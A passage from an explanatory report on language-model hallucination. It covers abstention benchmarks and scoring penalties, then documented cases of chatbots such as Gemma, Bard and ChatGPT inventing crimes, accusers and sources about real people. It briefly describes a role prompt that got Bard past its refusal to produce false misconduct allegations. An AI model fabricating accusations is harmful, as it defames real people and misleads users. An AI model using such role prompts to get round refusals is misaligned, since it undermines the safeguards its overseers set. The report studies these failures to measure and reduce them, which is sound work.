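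| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | Payoff prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% answered, 53.3% wrong | 29% answered, 22.0% wrong | 56% answered, 35.5% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% answered, 44.4% wrong | 70% answered, 32.5% wrong | 71% answered, 32.2% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% answered, 68.3% wrong | 0.2% answered, 12.1% wrong | 45% answered, 51.5% wrong |

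The percentages of wrong answers are shares of the questions answered. To measure how many correct answers the models withheld, the researchers required a best guess after every abstention and counted the correct ones. The simple instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold 53% of its correct answers, while the payoff prompt made it withhold 19%. Llama 3 8B withheld more than 99% under the simple instruction and about 20% under the payoff prompt. For GPT-5 mini, showing the same number of answers as under the payoff prompt, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, worked slightly better, with 32.3% wrong compared with 35.5%.

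The models did not seem to calculate which choice had the higher expected score. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for an error from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. Its error rate hardly changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8% in the matching test. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40, abstaining was always the better choice, yet GPT-5 mini still gave many answers, and 28.5% of them were wrong. The scoring rules probably worked as a general hint to be careful.

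### Fabrication rates in late 2026

The best assistants have improved considerably on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a demanding test of factual questions in fields such as business, law and health. The net score adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores abstentions, so a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. By late 2026, the highest scores were 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The questions have changed, but the revision removed ones that had become too easy, so an easier test does not explain the rise.

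The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. A low rate doesn't mean a model is useful, because one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Which model looks better depends on the penalty:

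| Points lost for an error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, as in most exams, Fable 5.1 scores higher. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, the points it loses for errors cancel out nearly all the points it gains for right answers. These scores are recalculated from rounded figures, and either model might have answered differently if the instructions had stated the penalty.

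Newer versions of a model do not always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. The newer model gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Some general rankings now include a penalty for fabrication. In the October 2026 version of its overall intelligence index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the index adds up the weighted percentages, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and abstains on the other 40 would raise its score by 0.10 points with one more right answer and lower it by 0.125 with one wrong answer. Guessing would then raise its expected score only above about 56% confidence. For a model that gets 20 right and abstains on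 80, the threshold would be about 38%, so the index discourages guessing less in models that get fewer questions right.

### Abstention in pretraining

Nearly all of these experiments start after pretraining. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey, found no research on abstention during pretraining. Its suggested experiments include measuring how examples of abstaining in the training text affect a model and adding a term for abstention to the loss late in pretraining.

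*I Don't Know* (2024) came close to the second idea. The researchers added a new token, [IDK], to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on ordinary text with a modified pretraining loss. Where the model would have predicted the wrong next token, the new loss moved some probability to [IDK]. For example, if the text said that a court convicted a senator of bribery and the model favored "fraud", the model would learn to give [IDK] more probability at that point. The method needs no questions or labels, because the text shows where the model was wrong. The resulting models expressed uncertainty where they would previously have made mistakes, and lost only a little of their knowledge.

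A model trained this way no longer simply matches the frequencies of its training text, so the mathematical lower bound on errors may not apply. One weakness of this training is that a wrong prediction doesn't always reflect ignorance of a fact. Many words can acceptably follow "The senator", and a model can fail to predict the one the author chose without lacking any information about the senator.

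SYNTH's developers put examples of abstaining in the training text instead, and their largest model abstained on most unfamiliar subjects. But SYNTH differs from web text in many other ways, so these examples may not fully explain the result. A cleaner test would pretrain two models on the same text, with examples of abstaining added for only one of them. To help with Corrowin, those examples would have to be about people who appear nowhere else in the text, as with the birthdays.

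## Recorded cases of false accusations

In October 2025, someone asked Google's model Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" The question is nearly the same as the one about the invented Senator Corrowin, but Blackburn is a real senator, a Republican from Tennessee. Nobody has accused her of rape. Gemma fabricated an accusation and added links to news articles that do not exist.

### The answer about Marsha Blackburn

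Blackburn (2025) quoted the question and the answer in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on October 30. In Gemma's answer, a state trooper alleged that during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, Blackburn had pressured him to get prescription drugs for her and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. The accusation is false, and the trooper does not exist. Blackburn ran for the state senate in 1998, not 1987. The links in the answer led to error pages and unrelated news articles.

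The answer closely resembles the Corrowin example. It begins with "During her 1987 campaign" rather than "Yes", and the table of first tokens for Corrowin shows that these two kinds of opening, a date and "Yes", were the main ones that led to an accusation. The user asked about rape, but part of the answer concerns drugs. That would be odd if the model were recalling a news report, but not if it were continuing its own opening. Blackburn's fame may not have helped her, because a familiar name can make an assistant less likely to abstain.

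At a Senate hearing the day before, Blackburn had raised another false story from Gemma, in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck was accused of child rape and she had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that hallucinations are a known issue and that Google was working to reduce them.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within two days of the letter. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* reported Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, although users of the site must state that they are developers. Dataconomy quotes Google as saying that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google's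 AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Gemma models returned to AI Studio five months later, and Google's changelog lists two new Gemma 4 models there from April 2, 2026.

### Which version of Gemma answered

Google releases Gemma both as base models and as assistants, and Blackburn's letter does not name the version. All the examples in Google's *Run Gemma with the Gemini API* use a model called gemma-3-27b-it, and the page links to AI Studio for trying Gemma. Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, a copy of Google's release notes, dates this model's release on AI Studio to March 12, 2025. The "it" stands for "instruction-tuned", so a model page, *Google Gemma 3*, has users put their input into a chat template first.

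The version of Gemma on AI Studio was therefore an assistant. The answer about Blackburn may not have come from AI Studio, because anyone can download Gemma, including the base versions, and run it elsewhere. But Google responded by removing the model from AI Studio, which suggests it thought the answer came from there.

If so, the case shows that a model can still tend to answer a question about an accusation by making one, even after instruction tuning. It does not show how the base version would have answered. The base version might have invented accusations more often, or it might have continued with more questions about senators. Researchers could find out by asking both versions the same question many times.

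### Google's explanation and Blackburn's

Google described the answer as a known weakness of a model used in an unintended way. Nusca (2025) reports in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* that Google said Gemma was for developers and researchers, not for "factual assistance". Blackburn called the answer defamation and a failure of oversight. In a second letter, on November 19, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had replied that such outputs were unavoidable in all language models.

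Google's point about the kind of model is reasonable, because developers use Gemma as a component and can add a search tool or a filter before the public sees it. However, users of almost any chatbot built on Gemma might ask the question about Blackburn. Removing Gemma from AI Studio made the question harder to ask there but did not change the model. Blackburn noted that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of other applications.

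She also reported that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when given the same question. This is good evidence that the false answer was avoidable, but weaker evidence that Google could have avoided it in Gemma, because Google runs Gemini on its own servers and can add web search and filters that users cannot remove. Anyone who downloads Gemma can remove a filter. By the time of the second letter, many news articles had reported that the accusation was false, so a model with web search could have found the correction.

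"Unavoidable" is too strong, since a model can answer "I don't know". But Google could reasonably say that nobody has built a useful general model that never fabricates.

### How to test the charge of bias

Blackburn also wrote that Google's models disproportionately target conservatives, whether on purpose or because of biased training data. Her letters give two examples of Gemma fabricating accusations against conservatives, herself and Starbuck. They don't include answers to the same questions about liberals, so they can't establish that Gemma fabricated accusations against conservatives more often.

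Starbuck's complaint against Google includes one such comparison. Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, produced arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to argue that "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, should be put to death for offending people. This striking difference comes from a single pair of answers, and the complaint quotes the request only for Ocasio-Cortez. Bard's arguments about Starbuck also drew on false claims it had already made about him.

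A proper test would pair Republican and Democratic politicians who hold similar offices, receive similar amounts of news coverage and have never faced an accusation. Researchers would ask the same question about each, with the same settings, and have people who could not see the party labels count the false accusations. Suppose the model falsely accuses 10% of the politicians in one party and 20% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed from each party is about

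7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The Senate is too small for this, but Congress and the state legislatures together have enough members. The researchers could then repeat the test with invented politicians, changing only the party. Any difference in the results would come from the party label, since invented politicians have no real coverage.

Neither test could show intent, which would require internal documents or evidence that Google chose training data or rewards to produce the difference. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. In the German studies described earlier, GPT-4o was more likely to reject falsehoods about the far-right AfD than about other parties.

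### Four other cases

The table compares the Gemma case with four others. All of them involve assistants, and every accusation is false.

| Person | System | What the user asked | True details in the false story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Gemma | Whether anyone had accused her of rape | A campaign for the state senate | Google removed Gemma from AI Studio for five months |
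| Robby Starbuck | Bard, Gemma and Gemini | Whether anyone had accused him of sexual assault, among other questions | His wife's name, his work in film | A court let the lawsuit proceed in July 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck | Meta AI | Questions about him | The 2021 Capitol riot took place | Settled in August 2025 |
| Mark Walters | ChatGPT | A summary of a lawsuit | The lawsuit and the group that brought it | A court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
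| A Norwegian man | ChatGPT | Who he was | His home town, the number and sex of his children | Complaint to a regulator in March 2025 |

### Starbuck's lawsuit against Google

The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025) is the most detailed record. It lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including claims of sexual assault, stalking, a criminal record and a shooting. Google does not argue that any of them are true.

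The complaint quotes one question almost in full, "Has [Mr. Starbuck] been accused of sexual assault". Gemma's answer began with a warning that this was "a very serious question" that needed "extreme caution and sensitivity". It then named a woman who does not exist and gave a fabricated account in which she accused Starbuck in November 2023, posted about it on X and filed a police report. The warning is typical of an assistant, so tuning seems to have changed the tone of this answer without stopping the fabrication.

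The invented accusers changed from one answer to the next, as one would expect if the model were sampling likely names rather than recalling a real scandal. The complaint records 15 accusers with different names in August alone. The first name Jessica appears on five dates between August and October, sometimes with a different surname. Jessica is a common name in the United States, so a model naming an American woman is likely to produce it.

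Other details were more stable, such as a non-existent article in *Rolling Stone* that appears in answers on at least four dates. This repetition is not evidence that the article exists, because a well-known magazine that publishes investigations may just be a likely source for such a story. But a user who asked again to check the story could have seen the same magazine named and taken it as confirmation.

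Some of the questions were loaded, such as one about how many victims Starbuck had. Gemma's answer was that at least eight women had come forward. At another point, Gemma retracted its claim of sexual abuse as made up, but the same answer still described the invented women as accusers, saying their allegations were really about mistreatment at work.

Google's AI may also have produced accusations without a leading question. A woman told Starbuck that a member of her mothers' group had asked it for a biography of him and found assault allegations in the response. The complaint does not give the wording of the request.

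The complaint also relies on Gemini outputs that it calls admissions. According to these outputs, Google had deliberately engineered a bias against its executives' political opponents, and false information about Starbuck had reached 2,843,917 users. These outputs are poor evidence because they are the same kind of output as the false accusations. A model's weights do not contain a count of the people who used it after training or a record of executives' motives, but an exact number is a plausible answer to a question about how many users there were. Usage records and internal messages would be far better evidence.

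The 22 statements Starbuck is suing Google over all date from 2025. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard fabrications the company had dealt with in 2023. The lawsuit uses the older Bard answers, which falsely linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, mainly as evidence that Google knew of the problem.

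Starbuck is seeking $15 million. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, the court had to accept the complaint's factual claims and ask only whether the lawsuit could possibly succeed, so the ruling does not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck. For the same reason, Adams did not reject Gemini's "admissions", although Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced them. Both sides can now gather evidence, which could include the full conversations.

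### Starbuck's lawsuit against Meta

Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025. His complaint alleged that the company's chatbot falsely told people he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and that police had arrested him for it (*Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, 2025). He was in Tennessee that day. The chatbot, Meta AI, is built on Meta's Llama models (Bloomberg Law, *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?*, 2025). The two sides settled in August 2025, with Starbuck agreeing to advise Meta on AI issues (The Star, *Conservative activist sues Google over AI-generated statements*, 2025), so no court ruled on the claim.

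Gemma and Gemini also placed Starbuck at the riot. Meta's and Google's models probably learned from much the same web pages, so their agreement does not confirm the claim. Many of those pages mention conservative activists and the riot together, so the riot is a likely subject for a false story about one. Complaints about Meta's error could also have entered the training data of later models.

This kind of association could partly support Blackburn's charge even if Google intended no bias. Models might invent different accusations about conservatives and liberals because the web associates the two groups with different scandals. A test for bias should therefore record the type and seriousness of each false accusation as well as the total number.

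### Mark Walters and the summary of a lawsuit

In May 2023, ChatGPT invented an accusation against Mark Walters, an American radio host, although nobody had asked about one. The journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He asked ChatGPT to read and summarize the complaint, which was on the web, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* notes that the real complaint did not mention Walters.

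In the other cases the user supplied a name and the model supplied an accusation, but here ChatGPT supplied both. Walters is well known for supporting gun rights, so his name may have been a likely one in a story about a gun-rights group. A request to summarize a document also calls for a summary, as a question calls for an answer. Even without the document's text, a model can write something in the style of a legal complaint, with parties, charges and a sum of money.

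On May 19, 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had warned that its answers could be inaccurate, and Riehl acknowledged that he had not believed the claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had argued that Riehl immediately confirmed that ChatGPT was wrong. His disbelief was only one of several independent grounds for the ruling, according to Wilson Sonsini. The ruling does not mean that the accusation was true or that every developer would win a similar case.

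Google cited this ruling in its defense against Starbuck, but Adams found that it did not decide Starbuck's case. The Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including about the warnings users saw. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false, whereas Starbuck alleges that he repeatedly told Google about the problem.

### The Norwegian complaint

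A man in Norway with no public profile asked ChatGPT who he was, without mentioning any wrongdoing. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. No such crime took place, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that the answer broke the European rule that personal data must be accurate. By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave the same answer about him.

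A model is less likely to invent a crime when asked an open question like this one, but it still can, perhaps because news stories about private people often involve a crime. The correct details made the story more harmful, since anyone who knew the family would have recognized the man.

### Early tests of assistants

Henderson and colleagues attributed the invented quotations and sources in such stories to the imitation of real crime reports. They also suggest that people believe these stories because most stories that look like them are true, chatbots are often right about other things, and many users do not know that chatbots fabricate.

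Three researchers, including Peter Henderson, ran informal tests on themselves in 2023. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 invented accusations about them, but GPT-4 did not. Bard declined to answer when asked directly what Henderson had been accused of. When the researchers put "Be a great private investigator" before the question, Bard produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct, with fabricated investigations and quotations.

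A prompt describing an investigator, whose job is to find things out, made Bard decline less often, whereas the description of a careful professor in the *TruthfulQA* experiment made a base model decline more often. This suggests that the effect of training an assistant to decline can depend on the role the prompt gives it, as a base model's behavior does. But the Bard result comes from a few questions about three people, and the paper does not report how often each answer occurred.

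Henderson and colleagues also warn against avoiding false accusations by simply training a model to say only positive things about people. Such a model would defame fewer people but would also hide real wrongdoing. It would still pass a test that checked only for false accusations like those described here.

### What case reports leave out

We cannot tell from recorded cases how often a chatbot makes false accusations. People have no reason to report a correct denial or a correct "I don't know", and many false accusations may go unnoticed or unreported. If users ask a chatbot a million questions about whether someone has faced an accusation, and ten false accusations reach the press, the chatbot might have made only those ten, a rate of 0.001%, or it might have made 100,000, a rate of 10%.

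The people in the reports are not typical either. Blackburn has a staff and a platform in the Senate, and Starbuck and Walters are public figures who could sue. A town councillor might never learn that a chatbot had told voters a false story about them. So although most of the named victims are well known, the cases cannot be used to test the prediction that obscure people are most at risk.

Most of the reports also leave out part of the prompt. Blackburn's first letter gives the question and the answer but not the earlier conversation, the settings or the number of attempts. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, a press report, notes that AI Studio users can change settings in ways that could make false answers more likely, and that nobody knows how Blackburn learned of the answer she reported. A false answer on the first attempt with ordinary settings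 would be much more worrying than one after fifty attempts at a high temperature.

Incident databases do not solve these problems, because they often depend on the same press coverage. The OECD's entry on Blackburn, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), is based on a news article, and its summary is labeled "AI generated". A count of such entries reflects how much attention incidents received as well as how often they happened.

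Companies frequently change chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so an old answer may be impossible to reproduce. The weights of gemma-3-27b-it are public and do not change, so researchers can still measure how often it makes false accusations. They could ask it the question about Blackburn a thousand times at several temperatures, then ask about other senators and invented ones, and count the accusations.
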